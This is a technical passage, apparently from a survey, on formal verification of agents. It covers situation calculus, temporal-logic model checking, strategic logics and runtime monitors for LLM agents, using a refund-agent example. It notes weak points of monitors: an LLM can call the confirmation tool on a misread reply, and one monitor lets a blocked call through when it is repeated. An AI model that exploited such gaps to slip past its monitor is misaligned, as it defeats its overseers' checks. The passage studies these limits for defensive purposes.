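Defining what programs mean also takes second-order logic. The Golog program δ* performs δ any number of times. Its definition needs the reflexive-transitive closure of the relation "one run of δ leads from s to s′". This closure is the smallest relation that links every situation to itself and allows runs to follow one another. The standard definition expresses "smallest" by quantifying over relations. Under this definition, δ* leads from s to s′ if every relation with these two features links s to s′. ConGolog needs the same closure for Trans, its one-step relation between programs, and defining it takes a second-order axiom in addition to the one for situations.

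Lin shows that the induction axiom for situations makes the other second-order definitions unnecessary. For each repeated program δ he introduces a new predicate Rδ with the axiom

Rδ(s,s′) ≡ s = s′ ∨ ∃s″ (s < s″ ≤ s′ ∧ Do(δ,s,s″) ∧ Rδ(s″,s′))

This axiom is first-order but circular, since Rδ appears on both sides. The circularity is harmless because each round of δ begins later in the history s′ than the one before, and the induction axiom guarantees that s′ contains only finitely many actions. If s′ could contain infinitely many, an endless chain of claims about Rδ could all be true, each justified only by the next. Lin handles recursive procedures by adding an argument that limits the number of calls, and concurrent programs by adding schedules that record which program performs which action.

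In *ConGolog, Sin Trans*, Fritz, Baier and McIlraith eliminate the program by compiling it, together with a basic action theory, into a new action theory whose executable situations are exactly the histories that the program permits. The construction resembles a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Here the places are positions in the program, and each token shows how far one thread has got. New fluents record the tokens' positions, and each action's precondition also requires that some thread has reached the right place. The size of the compiled theory is at most quadratic in the size of the program, even with loops, recursion and unlimited concurrency.

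Compilation eliminates the second-order axiom for the closure of Trans and the axioms that treat programs as objects, but it keeps the induction axiom for situations. Proving B for the refund agent then takes almost no extra work. The compiled precondition for a refund is the shop's rule plus a condition about the program, and the bookkeeping actions that the compiler adds do not affect any totals. The proof of B relies only on the shop's rule, so it applies to every ConGolog program compiled from this theory.

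### Updating what the agent knows

Progression is an alternative to regression for long histories. After each action, it replaces the description of the old situation with a description of the new one. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, consider this more practical because the description is updated only once per action and can then be used to answer all later questions.

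The new description must keep everything the old one implied about the future. Its general form is "there were some old values of the fluents that satisfied the old description, and the successor state axioms lead from them to the present values". This form quantifies over predicates, and Lin and Reiter proved in 1997 that in general no first-order description can replace it.

Suppose a fluent pairs paid orders one-to-one with shipped orders, leaving no order of either kind unpaired. An action then erases the whole pairing, but there are still exactly as many paid orders as shipped ones. If there may be infinitely many orders, no set of first-order sentences expresses exactly this fact.

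The difficulty disappears for local-effect actions, which change only facts about objects named in their arguments. The update then has only a few old facts to forget, and it can forget each one by considering both of its possible truth values. Suppose the agent knows that o1 or o2 has a pending request, and that if o1 has one, then the customer has confirmed 40 for it. The agent now refuses o1. If the request on o1 was pending, the customer had confirmed 40. If it was not, then o2 has a pending request. So the new description is

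¬Pending(o1) ∧ (Confirmed(o1,40) ∨ Pending(o2))

Claßen and Liu calculate how large such a description can become. Let n be the size of the old description, m the total size of the successor state axioms, and c the number of facts that the action can change. These c facts have 2ᶜ combinations of old truth values, and the new description contains one copy for each combination. A copy consists of the old description and at most c instances of successor state axioms, so its size is at most n + cm + c. Filling in the old truth values multiplies this by at most 4ca + 4c + 3, where a is the largest number of arguments that any predicate takes. The total is therefore at most

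2ᶜ · (n + cm + c) · (4ca + 4c + 3)

which they summarize as O(2ᶜ(n+m)). The exponential factor looks worse than it is. Every changed fact consists of a fluent and some objects from the action's arguments, so c is at most l·bᵃ for l fluents and an action with b arguments. For a fixed vocabulary, c is a constant no matter how many orders the shop has, and the size of the update is linear in n + m.

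Requests, confirmations and refusals each change one fact, so c = 1. When totals are written as a predicate, refund(o1,40) is not a local-effect action, because it changes the total on o1 but its arguments don't specify the old or new total. If we add both totals as arguments, a payment of 40 that raises the total from 0 to 40 becomes refund(o1,40,0,40). This action changes Pending(o1), Refunded(o1,0) and Refunded(o1,40), so c = 3 and the update has eight copies. But the agent can now specify a refund only if it knows the old total. If a colleague's notes could mean either 10 or 20, the agent has to look up the total before it pays.

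Two larger classes allow actions that change any number of facts. In both, the description of the initial situation must also have a suitable form:

- With normal actions, these wide-ranging changes may depend only on fluents that the action affects locally. The bound is O(2ᶜ(n+m)²).
- With acyclic actions, they may depend on one another as long as the dependencies form no cycle. The bound is O(2ᶜ⁺ᵈ(n+m)), where d is the length of the longest chain of dependencies.

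Claßen and Liu also prove that if the theory uses at most two variables, the updated description does too, and questions about it remain decidable. The same holds for theories that consist of universally quantified sentences with constants as their only functions. The two-variable result is not obvious, because forgetting a predicate can produce a formula that cannot be expressed with two variables.

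These bounds all apply to a single action. If each of twenty refunds multiplied the description by eight, the description would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. When the agent knows the old values, seven of the eight copies are contradictory and the agent can delete them, but it has to do this after every step.

### Theories for which verification is decidable

Induction and compilation turn questions about all situations into first-order questions, which may still be undecidable. One has to restrict the action theory to get an algorithm that always returns an answer.

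One family of restrictions relies on C², the fragment of first-order logic that has only two variables but includes counting quantifiers such as "at most three". It is decidable. Jens Claßen, Benjamin Zarrieß and others showed that for several kinds of action theory written in C², an algorithm can check a Golog program against temporal properties, including invariants like B and progress properties like D. Hofmann and Claßen (2025), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, review these results, which all depend on replacing the program's infinitely many configurations with finitely many abstract ones. The kinds of theory differ in what the effects of an action may depend on:

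| Theory | Restriction on effects | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | The effects of an action do not depend on the current situation. | Refusing an order clears its request. |
| Local-effect | An action changes only facts about the objects in its arguments. | A refund names the order and its old and new totals. |
| Acyclic | Which objects an action affects may depend on other fluents, but no chain of such dependencies returns to its start. | Suspending a customer suspends all orders placed by that customer. |
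| Flat | The formula that picks out the affected objects has no quantifiers, but cycles are allowed. | One clerk hands all assigned orders to another clerk. |

The refund agent must be simplified to fit C². Its fluents are small enough, since each takes at most two arguments besides the situation. But C² has no addition, so the author must list every possible payment as a separate action. An order that costs 50 dollars needs 1,275 of these actions, one for each pair of old total and new payment that adds up to at most 50. The program can also name only finitely many orders. The initial description may cover an unlimited number of other orders, but the agent can never pay anything on them. An algorithm can therefore decide whether B holds for the named orders, but the version for any number of orders still needs the induction proof.

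Hofmann and Claßen use acyclic theories to construct agents as well as check them. They divide the actions between the agent and its environment, and their algorithm searches for a policy that completes the program and meets a temporal goal whatever the environment does. The environment, for example a group of customers, may act any number of times before the agent can respond.

In *Bounded situation calculus action theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2016) instead limit how many facts can be true at once. An action theory is bounded by b if, in every executable situation, each fluent is true of fewer than b combinations of objects. Their example is a warehouse with k storage locations and a loading dock. Infinitely many items may pass through the warehouse over time, but it never holds more than k + 1 at once.

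For bounded theories, verification is decidable and EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. This result covers every property expressible in a first-order version of the μ-calculus, a very general temporal logic. Its formulas can refer to the same object across successive situations as long as some fluent remains true of that object. That is enough for D, because an order with an unanswered request stays in the fluent Pending. The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many objects matter at any moment. The algorithm can treat two situations as one state if they have the same pattern of facts and differ only in which objects fill it, and there are only finitely many patterns.

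De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories*, extend the result to programs. They store the objects a program picks separately from the part of the program still to be run. This leaves only finitely many possible remaining programs, even when the objects come from an infinite domain. Otherwise, each choice would leave a different program to run. They exclude recursive procedures and unlimited concurrent copies of a program, because both require unbounded memory even without any data. The refund agent could still be one loop that answers pending requests, but it could not start a new thread for every customer.

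The refund agent's theory is not bounded. Confirmations never expire, so they accumulate without limit, and every order has a total from the start. The theory also uses addition, which the restricted language lacks, although a finite table of sums could replace it if prices have a ceiling. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi show that any theory whose initial situation is bounded can be made bounded by blocking every action that would exceed the limit. Their example is a phone that takes no more photos when its memory is full. With this kind of blocking, the refund agent would eventually accept no new confirmations unless something removed old facts.

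The shop could instead archive each case when it closes and delete all facts about that order. If it also limits the number of open cases and the number of confirmations in each case, the theory is bounded, however many orders the shop handles. But archiving also deletes the total refunded, so if the customer later reopens the case, refunded(o) starts again from 0 and the agent can pay back the full price a second time. A verification algorithm would still correctly report that refunded(o) never exceeds price(o), because refunded(o) now means the amount refunded since the case was last opened. A permanent list of closed orders would prevent the second payment, but the list would grow without limit, so the theory would no longer be bounded.

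## Linear temporal logic: checking every run of an agent automatically

A bounded action theory is decidable because only finitely many objects matter at any one moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) leaves out objects altogether. Its basic sentences form a fixed, finite list, and each is true or false at each moment of a run. LTL therefore cannot quantify over objects, as in "for every order". But a computer can automatically check whether every run of a finite model of an agent, including the infinite runs, satisfies an LTL formula.

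### The temporal operators

Take one order, o1, and suppose that 40 dollars is the only amount the shop can refund on it. Four basic sentences are then enough: request, confirm, refund and refuse. Each is true at exactly those moments when an event of that kind happens, and at most one event happens at a time. The truth of a formula depends on the position i in the run:

- X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
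- G φ ("always") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1.
- O φ ("once") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some earlier position.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position. Properties C and D for o1 become:

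- C: G (refund → O confirm)
- D: G (request → F (refund ∨ refuse))

We can also write C without the past operator "once", as (¬refund U confirm) ∨ G ¬refund. This means that either no refund comes before the first confirmation, or no refund ever comes. A common abbreviation is ¬refund W confirm, where W means "unless". Adding past operators to future ones doesn't let us express any new properties of a whole run, but it can make a formula exponentially shorter.

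An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so LTL cannot express "at this point the agent could still refuse". That statement is about the different futures possible from a single point, so it needs a branching logic.

### Runs that end

Most customer-service conversations and most tasks given to LLM agents end. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced LTLf in 2013 to evaluate the same formulas on finite runs. The main change is at the last position. In the version that Hofmann and Claßen use, for every φ, X φ is false there because no next position exists, and a second operator, "weak next", is true there. "Eventually" now means "by the end of the run". The formula G F φ, which requires φ to be true infinitely often on an infinite run, only requires φ to be true at the last position of a finite one.

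Property D also changes meaning. On an infinite run, the agent may take arbitrarily long over each request, but on a finite run, D is true if no request is open at the end. Suppose the events are request, refuse, request, refund. D is true of the whole run but false if the record stops after the third event. If the conversation is over, this result is right, since nobody will answer the open request. But if someone cut the log at midnight, D counts as violated even if the agent pays the refund at one minute past. C is less sensitive to the cut because it is a safety property.

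LTLf is also simpler to work with, because ordinary finite automata can recognize the finite runs that satisfy a formula. Constructing an agent that meets a goal takes doubly exponential time in the worst case with either logic, but Hofmann and Claßen note that LTLf tools usually perform better.

### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

To check C, a model checker searches for a run that violates it. Suppose a programmer has written a refund agent for o1 with a bug: the code treats a second request as a confirmation. The agent has four states:

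- In *idle*, a request leads to *waiting*.
- In *waiting*, a confirmation leads to *ready*, and a refusal leads back to *idle*. Because of the bug, another request also leads to *ready*. If nothing happens, the agent stays in *waiting*.
- In *ready*, the agent refunds 40 dollars and moves to *closed*.
- In *closed*, nothing more happens, and the agent stays there forever.

The first step is to negate C, which gives ¬confirm U refund. This formula holds when a refund comes and no confirmation comes before it. The second step turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite runs. It accepts a run if it can read the run while visiting accepting states infinitely often. Three states are enough here. The automaton starts in *clean*. A confirmation takes it from *clean* to *safe*, a refund takes it from *clean* to *broken*, and anything else leaves it in *clean*.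 It never leaves *safe* or *broken*, and only *broken* is accepting.

The third step combines the agent with the automaton. A state of the combination, called the product, is a pair, and both halves move on the same event:

| Current pair | Event | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| idle, clean | request | waiting, clean |
| waiting, clean | none | waiting, clean |
| waiting, clean | refuse | idle, clean |
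| waiting, clean | confirm | ready, safe |
| waiting, clean | request | ready, clean |
| ready, safe | refund | closed, safe |
| ready, clean | refund | closed, broken |

The last step searches the product for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state. The pair (closed, broken) is such a loop, since the product stays there forever. The path to it is the counterexample: request, request, refund. A programmer can replay these three events and find the bug.

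The repair removes the fifth row of the table and makes the last row unreachable. None of the four remaining reachable pairs contains *broken*, so C is true of every run of the repaired agent, including runs where the customer asks and the agent refuses a thousand times before anything else happens.

The repaired agent still violates D. The negation of D is F (request ∧ G ¬(refund ∨ refuse)), and the search finds a run with one request, after which the customer never confirms and the agent waits forever. Any finite model that violates an LTL formula has a counterexample like this one, with a finite beginning followed by a loop. The programmer can add a time limit to *waiting*, or prove D under the assumption that every customer eventually confirms.

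### When the model gets too big

A formula of length m can need an automaton with up to 2^O(m) states. If the model has N states, the product has at most N · 2^O(m) pairs, and the search takes time proportional to the size of the product. So checking takes time linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a method that is fast on every formula is unlikely to exist. The length of the formula is seldom the main difficulty, because people write short formulas such as C, whose automaton needed three states.

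The size of the model causes more trouble. If only one amount is possible, the shop's record of an order has six reachable states. While the total is 0, the customer may or may not have confirmed, and a request may or may not be open. When the total is 40, the customer must have confirmed, so only the request can vary. Two orders have 36 combined states, ten have over 60 million, and twenty have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. If every whole-dollar amount is allowed, a single order with a price of 50 dollars has up to 51 totals and 2⁵⁰ sets of confirmed amounts. This growth is known as state explosion.

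Model checkers can delay state explosion by representing large sets of states with one compact formula, or by skipping sequences of events that differ only in how independent events interleave. For the refund agent, a person can do better than either method by noticing that the orders do not affect one another, so checking one order is enough for B, C and D. But that argument is outside LTL, and someone has to check it.

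LLM agents are poorly suited to this method because they make long plans with many tools. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to tasks with hundreds.

### Properties that LTL cannot state

For property E, a bigger computer would not help. E requires that there are never more refunds than confirmations, counting all orders together. Let the basic sentences record only whether the current event is a request, a confirmation, a refund or a refusal, on any order. Then no LTL formula states E. The proof is a version of the pumping argument from the theory of regular languages:

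1. Suppose some formula states E. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, so some automaton with n states accepts exactly the runs that satisfy E.
2. Consider a run with n confirmations, then n refunds, then requests forever. It satisfies E, so the automaton accepts it.
3. While it reads the n confirmations, the automaton is in n + 1 states, counting the one it starts from. It has only n, so it must visit some state twice.
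4. Remove the confirmations between those two visits. The rest still fits together and still passes through accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts the shorter run as well.
5. The shorter run has fewer than n confirmations before its n refunds, so it violates E. This contradicts step 1.

The argument assumes that the number of refunds is unlimited. If the shop had a fixed set of orders, their prices would limit how many refunds the rule permits, and an enormous formula could list the cases. E is easy to enforce while the agent runs, since a program needs only two counters. The proof concerns the finite memory of an automaton, a limit that also applies to every LTL formula.

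Property B for any number of orders needs quantifiers. In first-order temporal logic it is G ∀o refunded(o) ≤ price(o). A small example explains why such logics have no complete proof system. Give each order a tick mark that can change over time, and let Fin be the formula

∀o ¬Ticked(o) ∧ G ∃p ∀o (X Ticked(o) → Ticked(o) ∨ o = p) ∧ F ∀o Ticked(o)

Fin is true of a run exactly when no order has a tick at the start, at most one order gains a tick at each step, and at some moment all orders have ticks. After n steps at most n orders have ticks, so Fin can be true only if the number of orders is finite. For any finite number of orders, some run makes Fin true.

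Let φ be an ordinary first-order sentence that does not mention ticks. The formula Fin → φ is valid exactly when φ is true in every finite interpretation. If a complete proof system existed, a program could go through all its derivations and output φ whenever one ended in a formula of the form Fin → φ. The program would then list every first-order sentence true in all finite interpretations. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do this, so no complete proof system exists.

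The short induction proof of B still works. But when a tool for first-order temporal logic fails to find a proof, its user can't in general tell whether the property is false, the tool stopped searching too soon, or the proof rules are too weak.

### Checking programs that have beliefs and goals

The four-state refund agent is a hand-drawn model, and the real program may differ from it. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) check the program itself. Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which a program stores explicit beliefs and goals and selects plans that fit them. The checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can go back to any point of choice and try the alternatives. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), AJPF limits the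 work by building the product step by step during the search and by recognizing states it has already explored.

The property language adds five kinds of basic sentence to LTL:

- B f: the agent believes f, meaning that f follows from its stored beliefs.
- G f: f is one of the agent's goals. (This G is different from "always".)
- I f: f is a goal, and the agent has selected a plan for it.
- A f: the last action to change the environment was f, and this agent performed it.
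- P f: f is true in the agent's environment, which may be a simulation.

Belief is much simpler here than knowledge in the situation calculus, since AJPF only has to query the program's stored data.

Dennis and colleagues let AJPF supply every combination of inputs the agent could receive, instead of modelling the outside world in detail, and verify what the agent decides given its beliefs. The refund agent's version of C would be ¬A refund W B confirmed, which means the agent does not pay unless it believes that the customer has confirmed. If the buggy agent's code records the second request as a belief that the customer confirmed, the agent passes this test even though C is false of it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their guarantees to the system's decisions, not the effects on the world.

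*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied AJPF to vehicles that drive in a convoy behind a human-driven leader. One safety property, which has the same pattern as C, is that a vehicle that wants to join does not start to change lanes unless it believes the leader has agreed. AJPF verified the agent in around 12 hours. Most of the computation comes from the inputs, because ten yes-or-no inputs that can change at any time already give 1,024 combinations at each step. Checking the whole convoy this way was infeasible. When the researchers added two procedures for handling communication delays, AJPF could not verify any property.

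AJPF also could not handle timing, so Kamali and colleagues wrote simplified models of the whole convoy by hand and checked them with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. With a leader and three other vehicles, each check took less than 3 seconds. One result was that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They proved that the AJPF and Uppaal results can be combined if the environment AJPF uses allows every behaviour of the real one, and if no property mixes beliefs with time limits. The weak point is the handwritten models, since a mistake in them could invalidate the Uppaal results. The researchers checked the models against the agent's code by verifying some of the same temporal properties on both. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) later added reasoning about which stretch of road each vehicle occupies.

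All of this happens before the vehicle drives, so it does not slow the agent down, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out.

### Temporal rules for LLM agents

An LLM has no list of beliefs or library of plans for a model checker to inspect. One alternative is to check a plan before the agent carries it out. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) have an LLM translate a plan from English into a state graph and the expected behaviour into LTL. A model checker then tests the graph against the LTL formula. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-5 reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.3% at judging whether plans met their specifications. However, nobody verified that the state graphs meant the same as the plans.

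*AgentVerify* (2026) treats the LLM as a component that may choose any available step, and models the software around it as a graph of about 120 states. It has 23 LTL templates, such as "a human approves every high-risk tool call first". But its main experiment checks recorded runs one at a time, so a pass covers only that run. On 15 synthetic scenarios, this method scored 86.67% for accuracy, which the paper defines as the mean of precision and recall. Simple conditions checked before and after each action, with no temporal logic, scored 80.00%, and the difference was not statistically significant. AgentVerify's own runtime monitor scored 6.67%, because the violations stretched over more steps than its time limits covered. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

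Other systems check each action before it happens. *LogicGuard* (2025) converts LTL rules into Büchi automata and uses them to test the actions of LLM agents in Minecraft and in simulated households. An LLM generates the rules, so their quality depends on that model.

Several systems check tool calls against first-order rules. The missing proof system does not matter here, because a monitor evaluates only one finite record, which contains finitely many orders and amounts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies metric first-order temporal logic, which can also express time limits, to the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and STAC.

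*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) lets quantifiers range over the values that appear in the record. Users can add their own true-or-false functions, and one that compares two counts would cover property E. Rules with "eventually", such as D, can be checked only after the run is over. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure. In one setting, the monitor blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for two strong ones. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations. It was the worst of the three settings for four models because they had no chance to recover. Using the same rules as a training signal raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on kinds of task it had not seen.

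Agent-C, the monitor from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gives the strictest guarantee. Property C for all orders and amounts would be a single rule in its language:

```
before(refund(order=o, amount=x), True,
       confirm(order=p, amount=y), o == p && x == y)
```

Agent-C uses an automatic solver to check whether, after a proposed call, any continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the LLM generate another. If the conversation stops with a request still unanswered, Agent-C records the ending as an error.

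The researchers tested it on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. In this table, "compliant" means the agent followed the policy, and "successful" means it also completed the task.

| Model and task | Compliant, without → with Agent-C | Successful, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
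| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may need less correction. The 100% figures are to be expected, since the monitor rejects every call its rules forbid, so the success rates are more informative. They rose in every case, whereas the blocking monitor that Dantas and colleagues discuss left most tasks unfinished or unsafe, probably because Agent-C makes the LLM try a different call. Agent-C also made tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333.

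Even perfect compliance depends on how events are recorded. A customer's "yes" is not a tool call, so the researchers added a tool named action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval. The LLM calls this tool itself, so if it misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, it can call action_confirmed and then issue the refund. Agent-C will find a confirmation before the refund, even though the customer never gave one.

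## What an agent could do, can guarantee and will probably do

LTL cannot express whether the agent could still refuse a request, because that depends on more than one run. The possible runs from a state form a tree that branches wherever more than one event can come next.

### Futures that remain possible

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes such trees. It has the same temporal operators as LTL, but each one must follow a path quantifier, which is either A ("on every run from this state") or E ("on some run from this state"). So EF φ is true in a state if some run from there reaches φ, and AG φ is true if φ holds in every state reachable from there. "From every state a refusal remains possible" becomes

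AG EF refuse

Take an agent with two states. In *idle*, the customer may ask for a refund, which leads to *waiting*, or do nothing. In *waiting*, the agent may refuse, which leads back to *idle*, or let time pass. From either state, a refusal can occur within two events, so the formula is true. If we remove the agent's option to refuse, the formula becomes false. No LTL formula can go from true to false in this way, because an agent satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, and every run of the reduced agent is also a run of the original. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, used this argument to show that even EF φ has no equivalent in LTL.

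There are also properties that LTL can express and CTL cannot. Suppose a customer may ask for a refund at most once, and the agent always answers. Every run then reaches a point after which no request is open. In LTL this is F G ¬open, which is true. The closest CTL formula, AF AG ¬open, is false because, on the run where the customer never asks, a request remains possible at every moment. Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula expresses F G ¬open. Conversely, *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) notes that LTL cannot express formulas of the form AF AG φ.

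This comparison began as a dispute about which logic suits concurrent programs. Leslie Lamport had argued for linear time, partly because the branching logic he examined could not express fair scheduling, which progress proofs often assume. Emerson and Halpern replied that this was a defect of that particular logic. Their logic, CTL\*, allows A or E in front of any LTL formula and so includes both LTL and CTL. They still considered linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, since people mostly want properties that hold on all runs. They recommended branching time for specifying that alternatives must exist.

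CTL is also fast to check. To evaluate EF refuse, a model checker marks the states that follow a refusal, then repeatedly marks every state with a marked successor until there are no more to mark. Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, whereas the time for LTL can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

### What the agent can guarantee

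The quantifiers A and E do not distinguish between the agent's choices and the customer's. If a good outcome is possible, it may be possible only with the customer's help. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-time temporal logic*, introduced a logic (ATL) that keeps the players apart. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the players in group A have strategies that make ψ true on every resulting run, whatever the other players do. Let "within" be true while the total refunded on o1 is at most its price of 50 dollars. "The agent can keep refunds within the price whatever the customer does" is then

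⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G within

The models are concurrent game structures, in which all players choose an action at the same time and their joint choice determines the next state. In a small example, the payment tool no longer has its check, and every payment is 40 dollars. The agent can pay directly or email the customer a refund link. Because of a bug, the link pays out on every click, and the agent cannot withdraw it.

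| State | Total paid | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| *open* | 0 | The agent waits (*open*), pays (*paid*) or sends a link (*link*). |
| *paid* | 40 | The agent waits (*paid*), pays again (*over*) or sends a link (*link-paid*). |
| *link* | 0 | The customer waits (*link*) or clicks (*link-paid*). |
| *link-paid* | 40 | The customer waits (*link-paid*) or clicks (*over*). |
| *over* | 80 | Nothing changes. |

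Let Pre(Y) be the set of states in which the agent has some action that leads into Y whatever the customer does. The algorithm starts with all states where "within" is true and repeatedly removes those that are not in Pre of the current set:

1. The starting set is {*open*, *paid*, *link*, *link-paid*}.
2. A click in *link-paid* leads to *over*, and the agent cannot prevent it. Removing this state leaves {*open*, *paid*, *link*}.
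3. A click in *link* now leads outside the set. Removing this state leaves {*open*, *paid*}.
4. In both remaining states the agent can wait, which keeps it in the set. Nothing more changes, so this is the fixpoint.

The formula is true in *open* and *paid* and false elsewhere. The computation also yields a strategy in which the agent takes only actions that stay inside the fixpoint, so it never sends a link or pays twice. CTL gives different answers on the same graph. In *open*, AG within is false because the agent might pay twice. In *link*, EG within is true because the customer might never click, although the agent can no longer guarantee that within stays true.

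Alur and colleagues showed that checking ATL takes time linear in the size of the game and the length of the formula. Their more general logic ATL\* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, but checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### What the agent sees and remembers

The fixpoint computation assumes that the agent sees the entire state. Suppose it cannot see the total, and give it a harder goal: the customer must get the 40 dollars, and the total must stay within the price. If "done" means that at least 40 dollars have been paid, the ATL\* formula is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ (F done ∧ G within). Its truth in *open* depends on what the agent sees and remembers:

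- An agent that sees the total can pay in *open* and wait in *paid*, so the formula is true.
- An agent that neither sees the total nor has any memory must act the same way in *open* and *paid*. If it waits, the customer never gets the money, and if it pays, it pays twice. Sending a link is no better, since the customer may ignore it. The formula is false.
- An agent with perfect recall can base each action on everything it has observed so far. It can pay at the first step and wait from then on, so the formula is true again.

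An LLM agent's memory is mostly its transcript. If the software cuts old messages from a long conversation, including the record of the payment, the agent may move from the third case to the second.

Memory doesn't help if a human clerk may have paid the 40 dollars before the agent took over. The agent then starts in *open* or *paid* and can't tell which. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two readings of ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩. On the objective reading, a strategy has to succeed from the actual state. If that is *open*, "pay once, then wait" succeeds and the formula is true, even though the agent can't know this is the right strategy. On the subjective reading, a single strategy has to succeed from every state the agent considers possible, and none does. A shop presumably wants the subjective reading. The lookup tool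 from the situation calculus example would make the formula true on both readings, because the agent could find out the total before deciding.

With imperfect information and perfect recall, no algorithm can decide every ATL model-checking question. Alur and colleagues announced this on the basis of unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, gave the first published proof. For any Turing machine, they construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 play against agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly if the machine never halts. The proof works roughly as follows:

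1. Agent 3's choices create many different runs. Runs of the same length together represent the machine's tape at one moment. Some of them stand for one cell each, and others serve as links between neighbouring cells.
2. Agents 1 and 2 each observe a single fact, and not the same one. Some neighbouring runs therefore look alike to agent 1, and others look alike to agent 2.
3. An agent must act identically in runs that look alike to it. This carries information about the machine's reading head from one cell to the next.
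4. Any action that does not match the machine's rules leads to the error state.

An algorithm for such games would solve the halting problem, so none exists. The construction needs two partners who see different things, so it does not apply to a single refund agent playing against its customers. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees at least as much as the next. But a shop could easily have a refund agent that reads only the chat and a fraud agent that reads only payment records, so that neither sees everything the other sees.

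For agents without memory, the problem is always decidable. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which guesses a strategy that takes the same action in states that look alike, deletes all transitions the strategy never uses, and uses the CTL marking method to check the goal on what is left. The problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm could solve it using a solver for NP problems.

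This result measures complexity against the number of states, but the input to a real tool is usually a program much shorter than a list of those states. He and colleagues show that for such compact input the problem is complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, where the helper solves problems in nondeterministic exponential time. This corrects an earlier classification as NEXP-complete. They also find that the choice of reading affects complexity when formulas may only describe what a group can achieve in one step. With compact input, the problem is then PSPACE-complete on the objective reading but still Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete on the subjective one.

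### Naming strategies

ATL can state that a strategy exists, but it has no names for strategies, so it cannot require two agents to use the same one. Strategy Logic can. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it for games between two players who take turns, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of players who act at once. It adds quantifiers over strategies to LTL, along with bindings such as (agent,x), which assigns strategy x to the agent. The earlier property becomes

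∃x ∀y (agent,x)(customer,y) G within

Now let two agents handle o1 together. Both see everything, but each can only pay 40 dollars or wait. They can reach the goal F done ∧ G within if one pays and the other always waits. Suppose, however, that they are two copies of the same program:

∃x ∀y (agent1,x)(agent2,x)(customer,y) (F done ∧ G within)

This is false because both copies see the same history and follow the same strategy, so they always act alike. Either both pay at the same moment, for a total of 80 dollars, or neither ever pays.

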